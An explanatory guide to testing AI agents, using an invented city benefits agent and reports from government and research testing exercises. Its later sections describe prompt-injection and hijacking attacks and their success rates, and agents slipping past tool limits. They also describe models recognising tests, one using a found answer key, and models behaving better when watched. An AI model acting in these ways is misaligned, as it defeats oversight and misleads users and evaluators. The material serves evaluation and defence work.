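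## How is an AI agent tested, step by step?

Testers give an agent a set of tasks in an isolated test environment, record what it does, and compare that with what it should have done. The hardest parts are choosing the tasks and deciding what counts as a pass.

In this invented example, a city pays small grants to residents who can't afford a heating bill or a school trip. Its new agent reads each claim, checks the resident's address and income in the city's records, and can approve payments of up to 200 euros. It sends all other claims to a caseworker. The city wants to know whether the agent can pay people without a caseworker reviewing the claim first.

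Several governments have tried out such tests together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes from nine countries and the EU, published the results of its third joint exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It was the network's first exercise on agents, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later one. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking skills. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The models are now old, so their scores are of little use for judging current agents, but the testers were mainly interested in method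 and reported their own mistakes in detail.

### The claim and the exact agent

The city needs a claim that a test could prove false, because no test can settle whether the agent is "safe". It might claim that the agent decides at least 95% of ordinary cases as an experienced caseworker would, and that it never changes a bank account because of an instruction in a document. A single failure would disprove the second claim, but no test can prove it. A broader claim is more useful to the officials who have to approve the agent, but it takes more testing. The city should set the pass mark before it sees any results, because afterwards it would have more reason to choose a convenient one.

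The testers then write down which agent they are testing, including the model version, instructions, tools and permissions. Testing only the underlying model can't show whether the agent would misuse a payment tool, though it is cheaper and gives results that apply to many products. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole systems because these are what people use. The network's members agree on this, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, but haven't settled on the best way to do it.

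A list of tools doesn't always show what an agent can do. In the hacking tests, the testers took away the tool for running Python programs but left Python itself installed, and the agents often started it from the command line instead. Likewise, the city's agent might be unable to pay 570 euros at once but able to make three payments of 190 euros. Testers should therefore try to get around each limit as well as check that it exists.

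### The test environment

The city needs a test version of its system with invented residents, claims and bank accounts, and a payment tool that records orders without moving money. To build it, the city can copy its real software or write simplified tools. A copy will have the same quirks as the original, but it takes longer to build and may have a forgotten connection to a real system. Simplified tools are easier to isolate and to reset after each run.

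The joint exercise used simplified tools to test for fraud and leaks, but some were too simple. A mock search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't accept the site's usual search commands, so agents failed when they used them. Unrealistic tools can also show an agent that it is being tested. One agent, told to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, complied but described the task as an exercise and urged responsible use of "such simulations". In English alone, testers noticed at least two such cases with one model and five with the other. The agent in the city's test could also realize it is being tested if it sees an obviously fake resident, such as Test Person 1 of Example Street.

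The agent may also need to ask a claimant for a missing payslip, so the test needs a simulated claimant. A scripted claimant gives the same answer every time, which makes runs comparable. A language model playing the claimant can respond to unexpected questions, but its answers vary, so testers may not know whether the agent or the claimant caused a different result. For the same reason, the joint exercise replaced some of its model-simulated tools with handwritten ones. The city could use scripts for the main test and a language model to look for unexpected results.

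### Ordinary, rare and hostile tasks

The city's test might include these tasks, each with an answer that its caseworkers have agreed on in advance.

| Kind | Claim | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A heating bill of 140 euros, with all records in order | Pay 140 euros |
| Ordinary | A school trip costing 260 euros | Send to a caseworker |
| Rare | Two residents have the same name and date of birth | Confirm the address before opening an income record |
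| Rare | The claimant moved last week and the records disagree | Send to a caseworker |
| Hostile | One bill of 570 euros, split into three claims of 190 | Pay nothing and send to a caseworker |
| Hostile | A scanned bill with hidden text that gives a new bank account | Ignore the text and pay the registered account |

The joint exercise tested agents with three kinds of requests: openly harmful ones, ordinary ones that led the agent to a planted instruction, and ordinary ones that were vague or risky. One vague request was to send information to a person whose name matched several contacts. An agent that refused an ordinary request failed, even if it did no harm. Without this rule, an agent could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. The city's agent could get one by sending every claim to a caseworker, which would leave the city no better off.

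The testers can take tasks from public collections or write their own. In the joint exercise, most of the 156 tasks in each language came from seven public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Public tasks save time and make agents easier to compare. However, a developer may already have trained its model on them, and none covers the city's grant rules. The city would do better to base most tasks on old claims, with the personal details changed, and use the public collections for ideas about attacks.

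If those attacks are weak, an agent can pass the test without being secure. Some agents in the joint exercise copied a planted instruction from a web page or social media profile as ordinary text, without treating it as an instruction. They passed, but perhaps only because the attack was clumsy. Testers can reduce this problem by trying each attack in several wordings and places.

Testers also choose which languages to use. The exercise used English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the agent couldn't find the record and seemed to have failed. In the city's case, a claim might spell a name in Arabic script while the register uses Latin letters. The test should include that mismatch because it will also happen in real use.

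Someone also needs to check that each task can be solved. One hacking task sent agents to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both agents failed another task every time. In the attempt the testers examined, the agent couldn't reach a file on the internet that opened normally in a browser. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The city could catch many such faults by having a caseworker complete every task with the agent's tools.

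### Repeated runs and records

The agent may handle the same claim differently on another day, so one run isn't enough. The fraud and leak tests in the main exercise used one run per task, but the hacking tests used ten. In the easier of the two hacking collections, which has 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the tasks, and the other model for 57%. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five runs would be a sensible start for the city, with more for the attacks that could do the most damage.

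The testers must also decide how to combine the runs. Suppose the agent decides a claim correctly 90% of the time. It will almost certainly get at least one of five runs right, but it will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Counting any success makes sense for hacking, because an attacker may need to break in only once. The city should look at how often the agent gets every run right, because each resident expects a correct decision.

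Settings can change the results too. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, worsened the performance of one of the two hacking models but had little effect on the other (the report is inconsistent about which was which). Seah and colleagues recommend short trials to find the best settings for each model. Those trials are useful for measuring the most a model can do, but the city should test with the settings it plans to use with residents.

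For each run, the testers should keep the claim, every tool call with its input and output, the agent's stated reasoning and its final message. The test environment should make this record, because an agent can report actions it didn't take. The stated reasoning can explain a mistake or reveal a near miss, but it doesn't replace the record of actions. Canadian testers found many cases in Farsi where an agent called a task unsafe and then did it anyway.

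### Grading the result and the path

A simple program can grade most of the results by comparing the agent's payments with the correct ones. Grading the path the agent took is more work. A program can check whether it opened a neighbour's income record, but a person or a language model has to judge questions such as whether the agent's letter misled the claimant.

Using a language model as the judge is now common. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' introduction to the network's guidance, describes automated evaluation as a repeatable way to score responses without direct human judgement, and notes that a language model often does the scoring. A language model judge is the cheapest way to grade thousands of runs, but it adds a second AI system that can be wrong.

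A single pass rate can be hard to interpret. In the joint exercise's fraud and leak tests, the larger model passed 46% of tasks on average (about 33% to 57%, depending on the language), and the smaller one passed 23% (14% to 35%). Some of the failures were refusals of ordinary tasks or technical mistakes, so the larger model's 54% failure rate doesn't measure how often it behaved dangerously. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the ordinary tasks.

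An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. Both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers suspected that the models were worse at following any instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in that language as they became more capable. The city should therefore record separately whether the agent acted correctly, did harm, was too cautious, couldn't do the task, or ran into a fault in the test. It should also report results for each kind of task, as the French testers recommended.

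Some cases will still be debatable. The exercise's testers had to decide whether it was acceptable to send a doctor a patient's data with the name included. The city's caseworkers might disagree about whether the agent may ask for a full bank statement when one page would do. It is best to settle such questions before grading starts, or two graders will give the same behaviour different marks.

### Checking the automatic grader

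People in the joint exercise also graded the agents' runs, which showed how often two judge models were wrong. The larger model's grades differed from the human grades in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller model's in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the human graders. They treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They sometimes passed agents that had started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the human graders counted as a failure. In one case, a judge noted that the agent had begun the task but still graded the response as an "outright refusal".

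Clearer instructions can remove some of these errors. The exercise's first instructions to the judges described only ways to fail, and the testers later added definitions of a pass. The French testers noticed that the judges also had to decide whether each task was harmful, even though the testers already knew the answer. They tried a version without this question, so the judge couldn't get it wrong.

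In the city's test, two caseworkers could grade the same sample of runs without seeing each other's marks or the judge's. If they often disagree, the grading rules probably need revising. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the city should rewrite the judge's instructions and check the judge again on new runs.

If the judge is too lenient, the worst failures will be among the runs it passed, so it matters which runs people recheck. Suppose the city has 600 runs and the judge has wrongly passed ten harmful ones. If people recheck a random 10% of the runs, they have about a 35% chance of finding none of the ten (0.9^10). They would do better to read every hostile run that the judge passed, plus a random sample of the rest.

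### Shanghai's draft standards

The city could follow a published standard instead of inventing its own scoring system. Shanghai's AI industry association, SAIAS, has drafted two standards for testing agents. The newer one, *Artificial intelligence—Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026), is a draft for comment that defines four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | Task success |
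|---|---|---|
| L1, basic | Follows single commands or a fixed workflow under human control | Below 70% |
| L2, assisting | Completes tasks by itself within a set process | At least 85% |
| L3, autonomous | Plans and completes complex tasks | At least 95% |
| L4, collaborative | Coordinates people and other agents, and improves itself | At least 99% |

The benefits agent would probably aim for L2, because it follows a set process with fixed tools. Testers would examine it on five dimensions: understanding, decisions and actions, finished work, collaboration and learning, and safety and alignment. They would write tasks for every requirement at that level, preferably at least ten for each, and give each task a maximum score. The total score is the percentage of possible points that the agent earns. The agent passes if it scores above a threshold that testers set in advance, which must be at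 least 80% and should be higher where safety matters more.

The total score can hide serious weaknesses. If the city set 100 tasks worth ten points each, an agent that failed all ten prompt-injection tasks but did everything else perfectly would score 90%. SAIAS partly addresses this. Testers must deduct points for harmful actions, such as leaking private data, and may make illegal actions an automatic fail. The city should use that option for payments to the wrong account. The levels mainly measure ability, and because an L3 agent can do more without help than an L2 agent, it also has more ways to do damage.

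The draft offers three ways to combine people and automatic tools:

- For routine tests, a tool grades everything and flags uncertain results, and people check at least 10% of the rest.
- For high-risk decisions, people grade everything.
- For important milestones or published results, people and the tool grade everything separately, and a panel of experts settles the differences.

The last method would suit the city's first full test because it would also show how reliable the automatic grader is. Later tests could use the cheaper first method if the two had mostly agreed.

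The association's earlier draft, *Evaluation Metrics and Methods for Intelligent Agents* (2025), describes the method in more detail. Testers use fixed-answer questions to check knowledge and resistance to known attacks, and interactive tasks to check tool use, autonomy and recovery from faults. A judge model must be at least as capable in the subject as the model it grades, and testers must disclose its possible biases and have people recheck some of its marks. The 2025 draft also requires complete isolation from real systems, which is a better rule for an agent that can make payments than the 2026 draft's recommendation of an isolated environment.

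### The report and the next test

A good test report lets another team repeat the test. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department advises evaluators to give readers enough detail to understand and trust the results. The city should publish the agent's exact configuration, the number and kinds of tasks, the number of runs, the failures, how often people disagreed with the automatic grader, and what nobody tested. It can withhold the wording of attacks that still work.

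The city then fixes the problems and tests again. The testers should add new versions of the tasks and keep some hidden from the developer, who may have tuned the agent to pass the old ones. They should also repeat the ordinary tasks, because a fix could make the agent refuse honest claims, much as CDL's assistant became too cautious after its repair.

The city should repeat the whole test after any major change, such as switching to a new model or raising the payment limit to 500 euros, which would make fraud more profitable. Automating the test from the start makes repeating it practical, although people still have to check the grader whenever the judge model or the kind of task changes.

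### Software for tests in EU sandboxes

If the city were in the EU, it could run its test as part of a regulatory sandbox. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) divides such a project into 29 activities, from a helpdesk before the application to monitoring after release. It assigns the authority's officials to check whether a safeguard such as the 200-euro limit exists and is adequate, and technical experts to test how the agent behaves.

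Six of the 29 activities cover the technical test. The experts set objectives, choose types of test, find suitable methods, build the environment, run the tests and report back. These steps are close to the procedure for the benefits agent. However, none of them specifically covers repeated runs or human checks of an automatic grader, so an authority that used the list for agents would need to add both.

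The mapping also lists 15 requirements for the testing software. Some of the same researchers have since built such software, and *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the list to 11 by merging some items and dropping others. One of the dropped items is a register of accredited experts, which a small city without its own testers might need.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the benefits agent |
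|---|---|
| Tests tailored to each project | The city tests grant fraud as well as general knowledge |
| Compatibility with outside tools | Payment checks and caseworkers' marks appear together |
| Displays for different roles | Lawyers see wrongful payments, engineers see failed tool calls |
| Open-source core | The authority can inspect the testing software |
| Plug-ins | Another city can add tests for housing benefit |
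| Ability to run anywhere | Residents' data stay on the city's computers |
| Access according to role | The supplier can't read the authority's private notes |
| Automatic reports | One set of results produces a public summary and a full report |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody can quietly delete a failed run |
| Shared data format and storage | The authority can compare results from several cities |
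| Cybersecurity | Outsiders can't steal the list of successful attacks |

The Configurator is free, open-source software that assembles a test environment for each project. The city would start by filling in a questionnaire, and a language model would use the answers to write a profile of the agent. The model sometimes gets the sector wrong or leaves out affected groups, so the user can correct the profile. A tester then works with the agent's provider to choose tests from a catalogue, which has ten plug-ins so far, covering agent safety among other subjects. After the user decides who may see which results, the software sets up a test engine, a database, dashboards and a report generator.

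A provider that influences the choice of tests has a conflict of interest, because it can make its agent look better by leaving out a difficult test. The Configurator lists the chosen tests in its report, so the authority can see what is missing. The authority can also insist on a minimum set, which for the benefits agent should include prompt injection and split claims.

The pilot, which was part of a project run by EUSAIR, tested only part of this design. EUSAIR is an EU-funded group that prepares countries for AI sandboxes, and it stood in for the authority. The product was an Italian start-up's chat assistant that helps companies write data protection assessments in English, French and Italian. It isn't an agent that acts on other systems. Testers used one existing set of attacks and one new test, which measured how well the assistant completed the assessments in each language and with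 different models.

The attacks worked in a "non-trivial proportion" of cases. The start-up added safeguards, and a second round showed an "observable improvement". Buscemi and colleagues give no figures for either round, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards stopped most of the attacks or only a few. The results became an appendix to EUSAIR's exit report. Technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently, which is a good reason to agree on pass marks before a test.

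The testers ran both tests outside the Configurator and imported the results. The pilot therefore shows that the software can collect results from different tools and turn them into a report for an authority. The pilot didn't test the test engine, the questionnaire or the tamper-evident log, all of which the city would want to rely on. An agent also produces long records of actions, which are much harder to summarise than a chatbot's answers.

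Cities sharing one platform would also have to keep their projects separate. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish prototype that companies and universities can share. It checks each user's organisation, role and permissions before running a request. When the developers tried to reach other organisations' data and use forbidden functions, the platform blocked them. They did these checks by hand, and there is still no full set of automated tests to repeat them after an update. The prototype also only simulates allocating computing power, so its ability to run many large tests at once is unproven.

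The Finnish team found that its partners cared more about clear approvals and logs than about advanced AI features. The team's own logging nearly caused trouble because the development and deployed versions kept different kinds of records until the team reconciled them. Waseem and colleagues also stress that their platform isn't a regulatory sandbox under the AI Act, so cities that shared a similar platform would still have to apply to an authority for an exit report.

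## What can a test result establish about an agent in everyday use?

A test result can establish that an agent sometimes fails in a particular way, that one version of it reached a pass mark on certain tasks, or that a limit on its permissions held under the conditions tested. It does not establish how the agent will perform in everyday use, where users bring other tasks, attackers respond to defences, and the agent itself changes.

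### What a test can show

Failures are the easiest thing to prove by testing. Singapore's trial with Google, for example, established that Project Mariner could enter personal details that a form didn't need. Once someone has reproduced such a failure, no number of clean runs can show that the same version is incapable of it.

A test can also show that a version met a threshold, such as 95% of claims decided correctly, on the tasks it was given. But an average doesn't show how consistently the agent succeeds at each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of its measures, consistency, is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed at a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always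 succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents with the same 50% success rate can therefore be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same half of the tasks, its owner can give those tasks to people, but if it fails at random, its owner has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues also leave harm out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

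Tests of permission limits and stop functions can give firmer results when ordinary software enforces these controls. If a payment system rejects every order above 200 euros, a few dozen well-chosen attempts to bypass the limit are more informative than thousands of runs that check whether the agent obeys an instruction.

The test conditions still matter. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, warn that a software stop command for a robot gives no independent protection if it waits in the same blocked queue as the robot's other commands. An office agent could have the same problem. Testers should stop the agent in the middle of a task and while its software is failing, then check that a restart doesn't restore its old permissions without notice.

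### How much a clean record proves

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Asenion also used a 95% upper bound when it attacked the recruitment agent Savos.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 10,000 cases a day |
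|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |

A record of 300 clean runs can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails 100 times a day. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate only to about 1.6%, so for minor mistakes a nearly clean record is almost as useful as a perfect one.

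The number of runs needed depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would cause. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares an unacceptable failure rate p with an acceptable rate of p/2. Each run without a failure multiplies the odds that the agent has the unacceptable rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), which is slightly less than 1. A tester who starts with even odds and sees no failures in 520 runs, the size of one widely used benchmark, should put the chance that the agent has the unacceptable rate at about 7% if that rate is 1%, and about 44% if it is 0.1%.

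A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 clean runs to release the agent in the first case and 9,204 in the second. Safety benchmarks are therefore large enough for common failures but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones, so Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

Small error rates also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error about 95% of the time (0.999^50). At 99% per step, the figure drops to 61%. To complete 99% of its 50-step tasks, an agent would have to get about 99.98% of steps right.

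This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. In practice, an agent may notice that a search failed and repeat it, or build on a wrong figure and make further mistakes. Measuring success on whole tasks is therefore more reliable than multiplying scores for individual steps.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, the grader notices every failure, the test has the same mix of cases as real life, and the agent doesn't change. Tests rarely meet all of these conditions.

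Test cases often come from templates, which makes them less independent than they look. If testers write 12 kinds of claim and reword each one 25 times, the 300 runs give much less information than 300 independent runs would. The usual correction, which Kaur recommends as an approximation, divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per template and ρ measures how similar the results within a template are. With 25 cases per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

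Running the same test case several times corrects for chance results, but it adds no information about cases the test doesn't include. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of a small, older model gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts.

#### Attackers who adapt

Attackers break the assumptions more thoroughly because they look for cases the test missed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team hadn't used to develop it. The agent was the same in both tests, so the 11% figure reflected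 the weakness of the old attacks more than the agent's security.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. On five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly every attack would have succeeded within 25 attempts. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder than others, which is one reason to report each type of harm separately.

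Later competitions found the same weakness in many more models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. Even that low rate is a risk, because an attacker who can easily keep trying needs only one success.

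Kaur counts an adaptive attack as one trial, even if the expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last. A clean result is convincing only if the expert would probably have found any weakness that existed. Testers can check this by attacking a reference model with a known weakness.

Kaur's illustration uses made-up success rates for testers: 90% of campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. At these rates, a single campaign that finds nothing would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list, when the unacceptable failure rate is 0.1%. Laboratories often build unsafe and acceptable models for reference, but they almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

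### The weakest-evidence rule

Singh and colleagues offer a way to judge the parts of a test that a sample size doesn't capture. They use "AI sandbox" for any controlled setting with limits, monitoring and preserved records, and distinguish five overlapping types:

- **Simulations** imitate the world in which a system will act.
- **Digital twins** are models linked to data from a real machine or process.
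- **Security environments** contain deliberate attacks and faults.
- **Regulatory sandboxes** add legal or administrative supervision.
- **Agent-based environments** let software agents use tools and websites over many steps.

They then grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions. Several matter mainly for robots and industrial equipment.

| Dimension | What a reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Sensing and world fidelity | Do the inputs and surroundings resemble real ones? |
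| Controllability | Can testers vary the tasks, faults and attacks? |
| Observability | Do the records explain what happened? |
| Containment | Can the setup limit any harm? |
| Reproducibility | Can someone repeat the test with the same versions and settings? |
| Scenario portability | Can testers replay a scenario with other tools? |
| Timing fidelity | Are delays and deadlines realistic? |
| Network realism | Are connections and trust boundaries realistic? |
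| Actuator and plant realism | Do machines respond as they would in use? |
| Hardware and software integration | Does the test include the production software and devices? |
| Transfer evidence | Have test results matched results in real use? |
| Attack and fault injection | Are the attackers and faults credible? |
| Scalability | Can testers run enough cases for the claim? |
| Openness and auditability | Can outsiders inspect the code, data and logs? |
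| Governance records | Is there a record of risks, approvals and exceptions? |

The reviewer grades each dimension as strong, moderate, weak or absent for a specific claim, counting unclear evidence as absent. The reviewer also identifies which dimensions the claim requires. The claim gets the lowest grade among those, so excellent logs can't compensate for missing evidence about attacks.

#### A tool-using agent

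In one worked example, an agent performs well in WebArena, which contains working copies of websites, and in ToolSandbox, which provides simulated tools. Its developer wants to claim that the agent can safely use people's real accounts.

Observability and reproducibility could both be graded strong, because testers can record every action and rerun the same tasks. Containment is graded absent, because the test doesn't show that permission controls would contain the agent in a real account. If the test also omits prompt injection and irreversible actions, the evidence on attacks and on transfer to real consequences is weak. Since the lowest grade is "absent", the test gives no support to the claim about real accounts. It can still support the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with these simulated tools.

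Running ten times as many tasks wouldn't change the grade. The developer would first need to test the permission controls with accounts that work like real ones. Even strong evidence from that test would raise the grade only to weak until the developer also improved the evidence on attacks and consequences.

The rule helps protect against impressive but irrelevant evidence, though much depends on who decides which dimensions are necessary. A developer could leave out attacks by arguing that its agent reads only internal documents. Singh and colleagues require a reason based on the possible hazards and threats, and don't allow a dimension to be dropped because its grade is inconvenient. The grades aren't probabilities, and strong grades on every dimension wouldn't prove that an agent is safe.

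A developer can sometimes switch to a claim that is easier to support instead of gathering better evidence for the original one. It would be very hard to show that the benefits agent never wants to overpay, but the claim that no single payment can exceed 200 euros depends mainly on the payment system, which testers can examine directly.

### From the test to everyday use

#### Unrepresentative tasks

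Test tasks can differ greatly from what people ask an AI system to do. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot requests. On one measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other but 0.057 against the real requests. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. But a system's passing every test doesn't establish an upper limit on how often it fails in ordinary use.

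The best available remedy is to test on real past cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying details (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They used these counts to forecast the model's behaviour and, after release, compared the forecasts with its behaviour in real conversations.

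The method correctly predicted whether a type of prohibited content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts got 7 right. But one misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as predicted. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

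Agents are harder to test this way because the files and websites they used may have changed since. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools, and gave it the original record, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have these aids, the judge chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time.

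Outside testers rarely have such records. OpenAI found that public chat data is a usable substitute, but predictions get worse for technical and agentic failures, which matter most here. An authority could help by asking participants to let its testers use recent cases with personal details removed.

#### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise a test even when the task is realistic. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, which measures web research, and had then found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and Anthropic's research on models' internal states, which found signs that a model took its task to be a test in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

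Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests, and mislabelled about 5% of real conversations as tests. Obvious signs such as exam-style questions often gave the tests away. But this measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, asking the model doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test while doing the task.

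It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. In one study, when openly available reasoning models stated that they were being tested, this had little effect on their answers. In another, stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes more likely to misbehave when Anthropic suppressed such statements. Searching a model's stated reasoning for the word "test" gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises one, because it may do so without mentioning it.

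An agent that leaks a file during a test is able to leak a file, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A test is much weaker evidence that misbehaviour is rare, because the agent may behave better when it recognises the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, and the model has passed a test that it should have failed. Running the same test more times wouldn't reveal this.

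Their remedy is to run the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and report the difference. The conversations that Williams and colleagues rebuilt from real use would suit the second setting, since the model classified only 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. The comparison can't be made for tasks that have no ordinary version, such as a staged opportunity to sabotage an employer.

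Publishing test methods may make the problem worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites research in which models trained on documents describing how tests work got better safety scores without ever mentioning a test. Authorities should still publish their methods, but this finding is another reason to keep some tasks hidden.

#### Silent model updates

A supplier can change a model or its instructions without changing the product's name. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. They couldn't tell how much of this variation came from changes in users and how much from OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions and other settings. A test report for "GPT-5.4" may therefore not describe the system a buyer is using three months later.

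The best remedy is a fixed version that the supplier can't replace without notice, along with a set of tests that the buyer repeats after each change. Even then, a small set of tests will detect only large changes. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each version, and detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% requires about as many. A buyer who repeats 100 tasks will notice if the agent has stopped working, but probably not if its dangerous mistakes have doubled, so monitoring after release has to catch what the tests miss.

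#### New tools

A new tool can make an old test result irrelevant even if the model stays the same. CAISI showed this when it extended AgentDojo, a public collection of hijacking tests. It gave the agent access to a command line and added attacks that tried to make it run a stranger's program, send a user's files to an outsider, or send fraudulent emails to the user's contacts. All three kinds of attack often worked, and a good score on the original collection would not have measured the agent's resistance to them.

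Smaller changes can cause ordinary failures. If a database returns its columns in a different order, or a supplier renames a field, the agent might read the wrong figure. Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect by running the tasks with such changes and dividing the success rate by the rate without them.

The best remedy for this gap is to limit the approval to a list of named tools and permissions. Anything else should be blocked until someone has tested it together with the existing tools, because the danger often comes from the combination, as with an agent that can both read web pages and send email.

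#### Interaction among agents

An agent that passes a test on its own may behave differently when its inputs come from other agents. There is less direct evidence for this gap than for the others, and none of the fifteen research problems that Singh and colleagues rank is specifically about groups of agents. But the competition that CAISI analysed gives a reason for concern, because some families of attacks worked across many models and situations, and attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones.

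When one agent checks another, both may miss the same attack. If each misses 1% of attacks, both will miss 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but could miss as many as 1 in 100 if they share a weakness. Testing the agents separately can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

Testers should therefore run the whole group together, including cases where an attacker already controls one of the agents. This doesn't solve the problem for agents that meet other companies' agents in everyday use, since no tester can assemble all of those other agents in advance.

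#### Slow or rare harms

Ordinary testing is unlikely to detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Even thousands of runs may reveal little about whether a repair worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which 2,000 runs of each model typically produced no failures, either before or after extra training meant to make it more secure, so testers could not tell whether the training had made failures rarer.

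The paper's solution is to make failures more common on purpose, by reversing and exaggerating the effect of the extra training until the model fails often enough to measure. The researchers then use those failures to estimate the normal model's failure rate. This takes far fewer runs, but testers need access to the model's internal scores for possible next words, and the estimate depends on how well failures in the altered model predict those in the normal one. For failures rarer than about 1 in 70,000, Kaur thinks even a test of 100,000 runs can't provide useful reassurance, and that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence. A hard limit on what the agent can do is often the most practical kind.

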